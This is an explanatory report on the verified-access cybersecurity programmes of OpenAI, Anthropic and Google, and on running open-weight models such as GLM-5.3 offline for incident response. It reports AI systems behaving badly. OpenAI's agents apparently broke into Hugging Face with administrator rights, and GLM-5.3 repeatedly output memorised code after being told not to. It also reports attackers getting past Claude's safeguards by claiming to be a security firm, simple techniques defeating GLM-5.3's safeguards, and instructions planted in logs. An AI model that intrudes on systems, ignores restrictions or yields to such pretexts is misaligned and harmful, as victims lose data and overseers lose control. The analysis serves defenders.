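A classifier can't determine from the text of a request alone whether the accounting firm's responder is allowed to examine FILES01. In a trusted access programme, the provider also verifies who an applicant is and what work they do, then loosens its cybersecurity safeguards for that account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run such a programme.

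OpenAI's verified access programme is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now also calls Daybreak Access. OpenAI recommends the Daybreak Blue tier to most security teams and reserves Daybreak Red mainly for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission.

Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, through which it gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations in April 2026 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The project has verified at least 129,000 software flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Glasswing was never meant for a company that had just found an intruder, which would instead apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, whose Defense Access tier covers incident response. Glasswing's members are moving to that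 programme's highest tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation.

Google launched its Fairwind Program in September. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) describes the main offering as Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, combined with an agent that repairs code. More than 650 partners take part.

The table compares the tiers that a responder would normally apply for. Google's terms come mostly from Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

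| | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Anthropic: Defense Access | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults with a paid plan, organisations | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team |
| What the provider checks | Identity, intended work, and a physical security key for individuals | Photo ID, business registration, type of work, account security | Security history and record of ethical conduct |
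| Time to a decision | None stated | Target of two days | None stated |
| What opens up | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Much the same | Finding and fixing flaws, malware analysis, authorised attack simulation |
| What stays off limits | Most help with advanced attacks | Offensive testing, and in every tier extortion, mass destruction of data and similar acts | Anything other than defence and research |
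| How use is monitored | OpenAI monitors accounts, and approval brings no exemption from data retention | Anthropic keeps the data, and people review automated warnings | The customer must track its employees' use |

### What approval changes

According to OpenAI, Blue removes the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusals in place. In the company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attacks with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in Red, completed 95%. A responder with Blue should therefore run into fewer blocks, while an attacker who got Blue by deceit would still get little help from GPT-5.6 Sol with advanced attacks.

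Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A responder with Blue therefore has to choose between a newer model and an older one that blocks less. OpenAI is working on extending Blue to Astra. Astra writes many more exploits with looser safeguards, which is likely one reason for the delay.

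Defense Access includes Anthropic's newest models, among them Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It doesn't include Fable, but a verified responder loses little because Mythos is the same underlying model.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still see refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. OpenAI gives a similar warning in its troubleshooting guide and asks customers to contact support if a safeguard blocks a clearly defensive request.

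### A break-in found on a Saturday

Suppose the accounting firm discovers its intruder on a Saturday morning and calls in a consultant, but neither has approval from any provider. The consultant asks a hosted model to explain the program behind UpdateCheck, and a safeguard blocks the request.

Google's programme would not work for the firm, because even to apply, the firm would have to reach its Google Cloud account team at the weekend or first become a customer. Google says it will reply to eligible applicants as soon as it can, but it is giving priority to governments, critical infrastructure and large technology platforms.

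The consultant can apply to OpenAI immediately as an individual if she owns a compatible physical security key. She can't start the identity check without one, and a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. The check involves a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI states no deadline for its decision after the check, and its support staff can't overrule a failed check.

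Even with approval, she might be unsure whether she may use it for this job. OpenAI allows work on other people's systems with their explicit permission, but rules out extending access to customers or using it in "customer-facing workflows". A report for a client could arguably be either allowed or prohibited under these rules.

Anthropic's programme comes closest to helping. If its two-day target includes weekends, an application on Saturday morning should get an answer on Monday morning. (Earlier in October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days.) But approval would cover only the consultant's own systems. To use Claude on a client's logs, she needs separate approval for her service, which takes about another week, and she can't apply for that until she is in the programme.

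The firm could apply in its own name, since it owns the logs. But Defense Access is meant for people who regularly do security work, and a small accounting firm may not employ anyone who does. A firm that uses Claude through a cloud provider also waits about five business days after approval for Mythos.

Some intrusions last only about two days, which is today's target for answering an application for access. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July, and the last action the company recovered was on Monday afternoon. Under that target, an application sent the moment they got in would have been answered on the day the attack ended. The answer would still have been useful, because the investigation continued for two more weeks.

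Hugging Face got verified access from OpenAI only after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, eight days after the last action in the attack, that it had brought the company into its programme. Hugging Face had already started reconstructing the attack with GLM-5.2 when the two companies' teams made contact.

The offer also came from the wrong provider, since the models that had blocked the work, Opus and Fable, were Anthropic's. The terms Anthropic published in July limited its programme to Opus and Sonnet, so approval might have made Opus usable but would not have stopped Fable from blocking the work. OpenAI's programme was not an obvious fit either, because in June its listed uses for verified defenders included malware analysis but not incident response, which OpenAI has since added.

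### The case for caution

Some attackers pose as defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was taking part in defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

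This is strong evidence against trusting what a user says, but weaker evidence against verified access, because nobody had checked the attackers' claim. Still, a state-backed group could register a real company, hire staff and describe plausible work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, acknowledges that the extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

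An attacker can also steal or borrow an approved account. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it gained access even though Anthropic had restricted the model to a small circle. Wider access means more employees, contractors and passwords to protect. Anthropic limits its Red Team tier to 75 users per organisation and sets no default limit for Defense Access.

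A provider can also do much more harm by wrongly approving an attacker than by wrongly refusing a responder. The responder loses hours or days, and may find another model. Before anyone notices, the attacker could use the account against dozens of victims, who never agreed to take that risk.

Providers also have a less good reason to be careful. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 used export controls and also covered Mythos 5. A provider can lose a product over misuse, but hardly anyone will trace a slow investigation at an accounting firm back to a classifier. This probably makes providers stricter than a fair count of the harms would justify.

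### The responders' case

Responders object that the restrictions mainly affect people who follow them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London. He argues that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models, and that the gap will widen as unrestricted open-source models improve.

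Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, goes further in the Reuters report, calling for more powerful models "without restrictions" for all defenders, not just a selected few. He told Forlini that a team responding to an incident needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious payloads and an account that won't get flagged, and that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission".

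Delangue has a commercial interest in this dispute because his company's business is built on open models, but his point about permission doesn't depend on that. Even a fast and accurate approval process gives another company the power to interrupt an investigation. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and an automated monitor may flag a forensic investigation as such activity.

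The Hugging Face attack is an awkward example of the disadvantage Olejnik describes, because the attackers were OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards, rather than criminals with an open-weight model. Wider access for defenders would have helped Hugging Face read its logs, but stricter controls inside OpenAI might have prevented the attack. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

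Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, takes a position between the two in the same Reuters report. He wants providers to keep their safeguards but replace a single refusal layer for everyone with "controlled capability allocation", in which different users get different abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have since done roughly this. OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August, and Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October. The remaining dispute is mostly about who gets into the lower tiers, and how quickly.

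### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement is largely about how much extra harm an attacker can do with an approved account and how well the checks keep attackers out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are attackers. Count the benefit of approving a real defender as 1 and the harm of approving an attacker as 1,000. If the provider approves everyone, the benefit is 9,980 and the harm is 20,000. If it uses a check that passes 95% of defenders and 10% of attackers, the benefit is 9,481 and the harm is 2,000. The benefit then exceeds the harm, but the provider turns away 499 real defenders.

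To put numbers on the responders' argument, suppose attackers could do 80% of the same damage with an open-weight model. Each wrong approval would then add only 200 to the harm. Approving everyone would do 4,000 of harm and 9,980 of good, so even a programme without checks would be worthwhile.

However, defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did. If these also give defenders 80% of the benefit, approving everyone adds only 1,996 of benefit against the 4,000 of harm, and the provider needs its check again. Good open-weight models therefore support wide access only if they serve attackers better than defenders as a replacement for hosted models. That may well be the case, because an attacker can spend weeks setting one up and a responder may have only a weekend, but nobody seems to have measured it.

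#### How much safeguards hinder attackers

The evidence on what the alternatives can do is better. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same result on its narrow cyber tasks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

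Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this progress means restricting access no longer achieves much. That seems too strong, because a four-month lead gives defenders that long to find and fix flaws with the better model, and AISI treats the gap as time for them to act. The advantage is temporary, though, and matters much more for finding new flaws than for reading logs.

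Attackers also kept using hosted models when they had other options, perhaps only for convenience. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's article *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

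That study can't show how many attackers had already switched to open-weight models, and it ends three months before GLM-5.2 came out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extends the coverage to August. Its cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop, so not all attackers had switched by then. But the cases also show that ordinary safeguards fail to stop some attackers, which somewhat weakens the argument for denying responders access.

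Forensic access probably adds little harm. An attacker gains much less from an explanation of a log than from a working exploit, and GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate for advanced attack requests barely changed under Blue. Defense Access may carry more risk because it gives users Anthropic's strongest models and covers validating vulnerabilities as well as log work.

#### How well identity checks work

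None of the three providers gives an error rate in its programme's terms, so the evidence on errors is anecdotal. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being told that the account was ineligible. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. At least one of the two decisions was therefore either based on something other than identity or a mistake.

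OpenAI has admitted to one mistake, a technical problem in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It hasn't said how many accounts were affected or whether the problem had let in people who should have failed verification.

Even a perfect identity check would establish only who somebody is, so a dishonest employee of a real security firm would pass. But the check makes that employee easier to find afterwards, which may deter an ordinary criminal but not a foreign intelligence service.

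The checks also exclude some real defenders by design. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which could include a forensic laboratory that examines computers for the police.

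Providers could do a lot to settle this part of the dispute by publishing how many approved accounts they later banned for misuse, and how many rejected applicants succeeded on appeal or when they reapplied. If almost none of several thousand approved accounts turned out to be malicious, the case for faster approval would be much stronger, although the count would omit undetected misuse.

### Approval before a break-in

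The easiest remedy for the Saturday problem is to apply on an ordinary weekday, before an intrusion. An organisation with its own security staff can do this with little effort, and the two-day wait then doesn't matter. It should also test the access regularly, because approval can lapse. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires Defense Access users to have phishing-resistant logins and to stop using long-lived API keys. An individual OpenAI user who loses every security key and has to recover the account waits at least 48 hours, which could be the whole weekend.

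This advice is less useful to the accounting firm, which has no security team and little reason to think about model safeguards until it needs them. For such firms, relying on a response company's approval is more promising. Anthropic lets an approved company run a managed service, in which the company's own staff use Claude on a customer's systems and deliver only finished work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI's partner programme lets approved security companies build its models into their own services. If the firm phones one of these companies on Saturday morning, the work can start that day.

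This arrangement also makes the check easier, because a provider can examine several hundred response companies far more thoroughly than it could examine every victim. Response companies also have contracts and reputations to lose. Their services are still uneven. Of the partners listed in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Proofpoint offers an agent for security investigations, while Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 uses the models to look for weaknesses and possible attack paths.

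It also has drawbacks. A large attack could fill every response company's schedule. An account that handles many victims' logs is a better target for thieves than one that handles a single firm's. Anthropic also bars a managed service's customers from seeing the model's raw output, so the accounting firm would depend on the response company to check each finding against the logs. And companies like Hugging Face, which investigate their own intrusions, would still need separate approval.

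### Emergency access

None of the three providers describes an emergency route for victims who have not yet been approved. The obvious objection is that attackers would use it, since they could easily invent a break-in and give urgency as a plausible reason for fewer checks.

The objection is much stronger for some tasks than for others. If a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, emergency access is worthwhile only when fewer than one applicant in 1,001 is an attacker. If it does 10 times as much, the threshold is one in 11. An emergency tier should therefore allow only analysis of existing evidence, such as explaining commands, decoding payloads and building a timeline. It could run on an older model and expire after three days, with a person at the provider reviewing any warnings. An approved response company or a national cybersecurity agency could vouch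 for the victim by phone.

This would not remove the risk entirely, because a decoded payload may be working attack code. The provider would also have to pay staff to answer the phone at weekends. But the accounting firm would get help on Saturday with the task the safeguard had blocked, and an impostor would gain little from it.

A provider could address Delangue's worry about flagged accounts more simply for already approved responders by promising that, during a declared incident, a person will review the case before any automated system suspends the account. Anthropic already requires human review of automated warnings by default, so it would mainly have to commit to doing that review quickly and before any suspension.

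## Running an open-weight model on the responder's own machines

A responder who runs an open-weight model does not need a provider's approval. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before a break-in. A team that starts afterwards has to find hardware, download several hundred gigabytes and learn to run the model while the intruder may still be in the network.

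### Choosing a model and checking the download

The choice of model depends mainly on how well it investigates, how much memory it needs and what its licence allows. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which came with the permissive MIT licence. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has a custom licence, according to *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out graphics processors. That licence requires companies that earn more than $10 billion a year and sell access to models to pass a security review by the developer, Z.ai, but this affects hardly any incident responders.

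The team then has to check that it has downloaded the real model. Martinez (2026) describes a fake OpenAI repository that appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026, became the site's top trending model within 18 hours and drew about 244,000 downloads. The repository included a program that downloaded data-stealing software onto Windows machines.

A responder can avoid most of this risk by downloading from the developer's own account, checking the files' digests against the published ones and not running any code that comes with the weights. The last rule can be awkward to follow. For example, GPUStack's *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, a compressed version of GLM-5.3, works with one common server program only if the user lets the program load a Python file from the download. The file may well be harmless, but somebody should read it before loading it.

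### How much memory GLM-5.3 needs

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors that run it. The calculation is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, the set-up guide for a widely used program that runs models, gives the size as about 743 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 743 billion bytes, or 743 GB.

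| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,486 GB | Several machines |
| 8 | 743 GB | One machine with eight 141 GB processors (1,128 GB) |
| 4 | 372 GB | Four 141 GB processors (564 GB) |

The real files are slightly larger. JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, an 8-bit copy, takes about 756 GB on disk. GPUStack's 4-bit version takes about 400 GB, because it keeps about 4% of the parameters at higher precision. The model uses only 39 billion parameters per token, but which ones it uses varies from token to token, so all the parameters have to be in memory.

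The remaining memory holds a cache of intermediate results for the text the model is working on. On a machine with eight 141 GB processors, GPUStack found that this cache could hold about 608,000 tokens with the 8-bit version and 1.26 million with the 4-bit version. Agents running at the same time share the cache, so if each needs 100,000 tokens, the machine can run six agents with the 8-bit version or twelve with the 4-bit version. Hugging Face's log, estimated earlier at 2.1 million tokens, would not fit in either cache, so a responder would still have to split it up or search it with scripts.

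### What compression costs in quality

Quantisation saves memory by rounding the parameters. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so GPUStack's version gives each group of 128 parameters its own scale to keep the rounding errors small.

GPUStack gave both versions 198 graduate-level science questions, four times each. The 8-bit version answered 89.65% correctly and the 4-bit version 90.28%. That difference of five answers out of 792 could easily be chance. The two versions were also almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. The publisher ran these tests itself, and the sample is small enough to miss a real loss of about two percentage points.

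Multiple-choice science questions are also a poor test of log analysis. A model that gets one digit of an address wrong produces a useless indicator of compromise, and neither test would catch that error. A responder who plans to use a 4-bit version could rent a larger machine for a day and compare both versions on an old log.

Smaller models need less hardware. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists Z.ai's smaller model at 320 billion parameters, or 320 GB at 8 bits per parameter. One user describes running it offline on two GPUs, with part of the work on the server's CPU, in *GLM-5.3-Flash FP8 running on 2×L40S (sm_89) + EPYC 9845*.

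A reader who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B would be enough for small organisations that have been attacked. The model needs only 27 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single large graphics processor. It is less clear whether it investigates well enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in SIABENCH averaged 7%, but that model is old. Cadet and colleagues also found that a small model does better when a program has already picked out the evidence.

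### Money and skills

On 27 November 2026, Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for eight H200 processors, enough to run the 8-bit version of GLM-5.3. At that rate, a 48-hour weekend would cost about $1,870 and two weeks about $13,100. Many victims can afford that, but using a rented machine means that the logs and stolen credentials leave the victim's premises. A team that can't accept this has to own its hardware, and Cisco Talos warns that buying graphics processors can take months.

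In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS Institute course on using local models in forensics, lists lower costs among their benefits for people who process a lot of data. For a model as large as GLM-5.3, the saving is doubtful. Spheron calculated in August that renting eight processors around the clock would cost less than Z.ai's hosted service only above about 3.36 billion output tokens a month. But at the 175 tokens per second Spheron assumes, the machine would produce only about 450 million a month.

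Spheron's speed figure may be too low. GPUStack measured almost 1,700 tokens per second on similar hardware with 128 short requests running at once, which would be enough. But a response team would have to keep the machine that busy day and night, and most teams have quiet weeks. DeGrazia's argument is more convincing for small models on computers that a laboratory already owns.

Speed shouldn't be much of a problem for a single investigation. GPUStack's machine read about 3,700 tokens per second, so one pass over a log the size of Hugging Face's would take about ten minutes, plus the time to write the answers.

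Skilled staff may be harder to find than the money. Somebody has to install the model, fix it when it crashes and notice when a wrong setting makes its output worse. The accounting firm in the Reed case has nobody who could do this, and hiring someone for a break-in that may never happen would make little sense. A response company could use the same machine and staff for many victims.

### Keeping the analysis away from the intruder

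OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Analysing logs on machines that an intruder may control could reveal the whole investigation to the intruder. The model should therefore run on a separate machine, with accounts and passwords that have never been used on the victim's network.

The machine that runs the model needs strong protection because, after the analysis, it may hold a decoded list of every credential the intruder stole. Keeping the work in-house removes one outside company that could leak the list, but the list could still leak from the responder's own machine.

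Once the responder has copied the logs over, the machine needs no internet connection. Without one, an agent can't alert the intruder by downloading a payload from an address it found in a log. It also can't send data out, even if it follows instructions planted in the logs. But it can't look up who owns an unfamiliar address, so a person has to do that on another computer.

The model only produces text. A separate agent program lets it search logs, run scripts and decode data, and that program should work on read-only copies of the evidence. vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so the same agent program can often use either. Two models can interpret the same prompt differently, so DeGrazia's claim that many workflows can switch between local and commercial models "seamlessly" may be true only of the software. Cisco Talos lists the work of keeping the models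 consistent as a drawback of using both.

The responder also has to keep the records that a provider might otherwise keep. These should include the digest of the model file, the settings and any refusals, as well as the prompts and raw tool output that Protocol SIFT saves. An advantage of a downloaded model is that the team can test exactly the version it will use, because the file on its disk stays the same, whereas a provider may change a hosted model without the customer noticing.

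### Rehearsing on an old incident

The SANS Institute also advises teams to test an open-weight model with strong cybersecurity skills before they need it. The best test case is an old incident whose timeline the team has already settled. The team can then count the steps the model finds, the false ones it adds, and the hours the whole process takes.

The incident used to test the model should be one that nobody has written about publicly. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model looked for flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model could similarly reconstruct a famous intrusion partly from news reports it was trained on, even without internet access.

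In another test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. In a rehearsal, a team could tell the agent not to open a certain folder, then check the record of opened files. If the folder is important, the team should also block access to it, even if the agent obeyed the instruction in rehearsal.

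A rehearsal should also count refusals, because running a model locally removes the provider's classifiers but not the tendency to refuse that the model learned in training. Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of requests in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied. GLM-5.3 will probably refuse much less often. It refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, and requests to explain an attack should be less likely to trigger refusals than requests to carry one out.

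### Open-weight and hosted models on the same cases

Two of the benchmarks discussed earlier tested open-weight and hosted models on the same investigations. In *SecRespond*, the open-weight GLM-5.1 detected nearly as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and more if Claude scores zero for the server it refused to investigate.

In DiagChain, GLM-5.2 found much less of the relevant evidence than GPT-5.5 did, but cited almost as much of it in its timelines. An open-weight model therefore seems to fall further behind when it has to search a large log than when it already has the evidence.

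Neither comparison includes GLM-5.3 or the current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In more general tests, GLM-5.2 was about half a year behind the leading models. CAISI found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. AISI estimated that it was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from early and mid-2025. AISI's tasks measure attack skills, so the results are indirect evidence about forensic work.

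### Cisco Talos's case for independence

Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to provider safeguards a "safety penalty". It wants them to have "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation itself decides what its AI may do. It doesn't propose dropping safeguards altogether, but wants security teams to control their own. The company describes four ways to get there:

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main drawback |
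|---|---|---|
| The team runs the model on its own or dedicated hardware | Full control | High cost, scarce hardware and skills |
| An outside company runs a model that the team chooses | No hardware to manage | Dedicated machines are scarce, and shared ones may bring the filters back |
| A hosted model does most of the work, and a local one takes over refused requests | Little initial investment | Two models to keep consistent |
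| An industry group shares one model | Members split the cost | Members must agree on rules, and all may need it at once |

Hugging Face's experience supports the core of this argument. A customer can't overrule a provider's classifier in the middle of an investigation, and even approved access can end at the provider's discretion. But Cisco Talos goes too far in also arguing that defenders increasingly accept these restrictions "without getting a capability edge in return", given the gap of about half a year. The restrictions have also eased since it published the argument in August. Anthropic reports fewer blocks for its latest Fable model, and incident responders can now apply for Defense Access.

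Running a model locally also doesn't prevent wrong answers. In the earlier invented example, a hosted model found 45 of an intrusion's 50 steps when nothing was blocked, and 36 when safeguards blocked chunks containing ten of the steps. Suppose a local model finds 80% of the steps in whatever it reads, and safeguards block the hosted model in one investigation in ten.

- The hosted model alone finds an average of 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 36 = 44.1 steps.
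- The local model alone finds 40.
- If the local model reads only the blocked chunks, it adds eight steps to the hosted model's 36. The average is then 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 44 = 44.9.

With these numbers, a team that moved everything to the local model would do worse than one that accepted the blocks. The combination does best, and DeGrazia also recommends using both kinds of model. However, the hosted provider still receives most of the log. A team that can't allow that for confidentiality reasons has a good reason to choose the local model, even if it misses more.

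Cisco Talos recommends that teams start by measuring their refusal rate. This is useful, but a rate from ordinary weeks could be badly misleading, because refusals probably cluster in investigations with a lot of attack material. Teams should measure the rate on the log of a real intrusion, and measure accuracy too. If they measure only refusals, a model that answers everything will score best, even if some of its answers are wrong.

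### GLM-5.3 in attackers' hands

A model that rarely refuses requests is as useful to criminals as it is to responders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run agents could help criminals with many tasks at once. Running a model privately protects a victim's credentials, but it also prevents a provider from noticing a criminal's misuse and closing the account.

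Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques still defeated the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

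Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted access works. But their view of the model's abilities has independent support. They quote CAISI, which on 17 September assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. GLM-5.3 also achieved the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, although it completed only three of the 13 attack scenarios at least once.

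Better safeguards on the released model might not have lasted anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) estimate that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

None of this makes the model less useful to a responder. Once the weights are public, a forensic team that downloads them gives attackers nothing new. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders. The evidence is mainly relevant to whether developers should publish such weights, and to how much more harm would result if hosted models had weaker safeguards.

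Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This makes sense for explaining a log, which GLM-5.2 did without trouble, but less sense for writing exploits, where even a few months' lead over Chinese models gives defenders time to fix flaws. Hugging Face, the victim in the case he cites, said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

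### Whether the developer's country matters

The two House committees' report, published on 20 November 2026, warns American companies against Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report looks closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which used such models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If the government adopted this recommendation, some responders could no longer use GLM-5.3, however well it performed.

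A team can replace the model on a forensic machine by loading another file and repeating the rehearsal. One of the committees' main arguments, that companies will find Chinese models hard to remove once they have built products on them, therefore hardly applies here.

The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This warning is more relevant to an offline machine, which can stop a model from sending data out but not from omitting something from a report. If a responder suspected a Chinese state-backed group, a Chinese model that had learned to overlook that group's traces would be a serious problem. There is no sign that GLM-5.3 does this, but a rehearsal on an ordinary criminal case wouldn't reveal it if it did. The sensible precaution is to run a second model from a developer in another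 country on the same logs and examine the differences.

Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but points out that a ban on them would have denied Hugging Face GLM-5.2, the model that worked. In its scenario, the company would have had only the American models it tried first. This somewhat overstates the effect of a ban, because other open-weight models existed, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. They would probably have done the job less well, since CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

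A team that rules out Chinese models may have to accept a weaker one. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese, and Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at developing exploits in tests by CAISI. But exploit tests don't measure how well a model analyses logs, so the team should try a model from another country on logs from an old intrusion before assuming it is worse.
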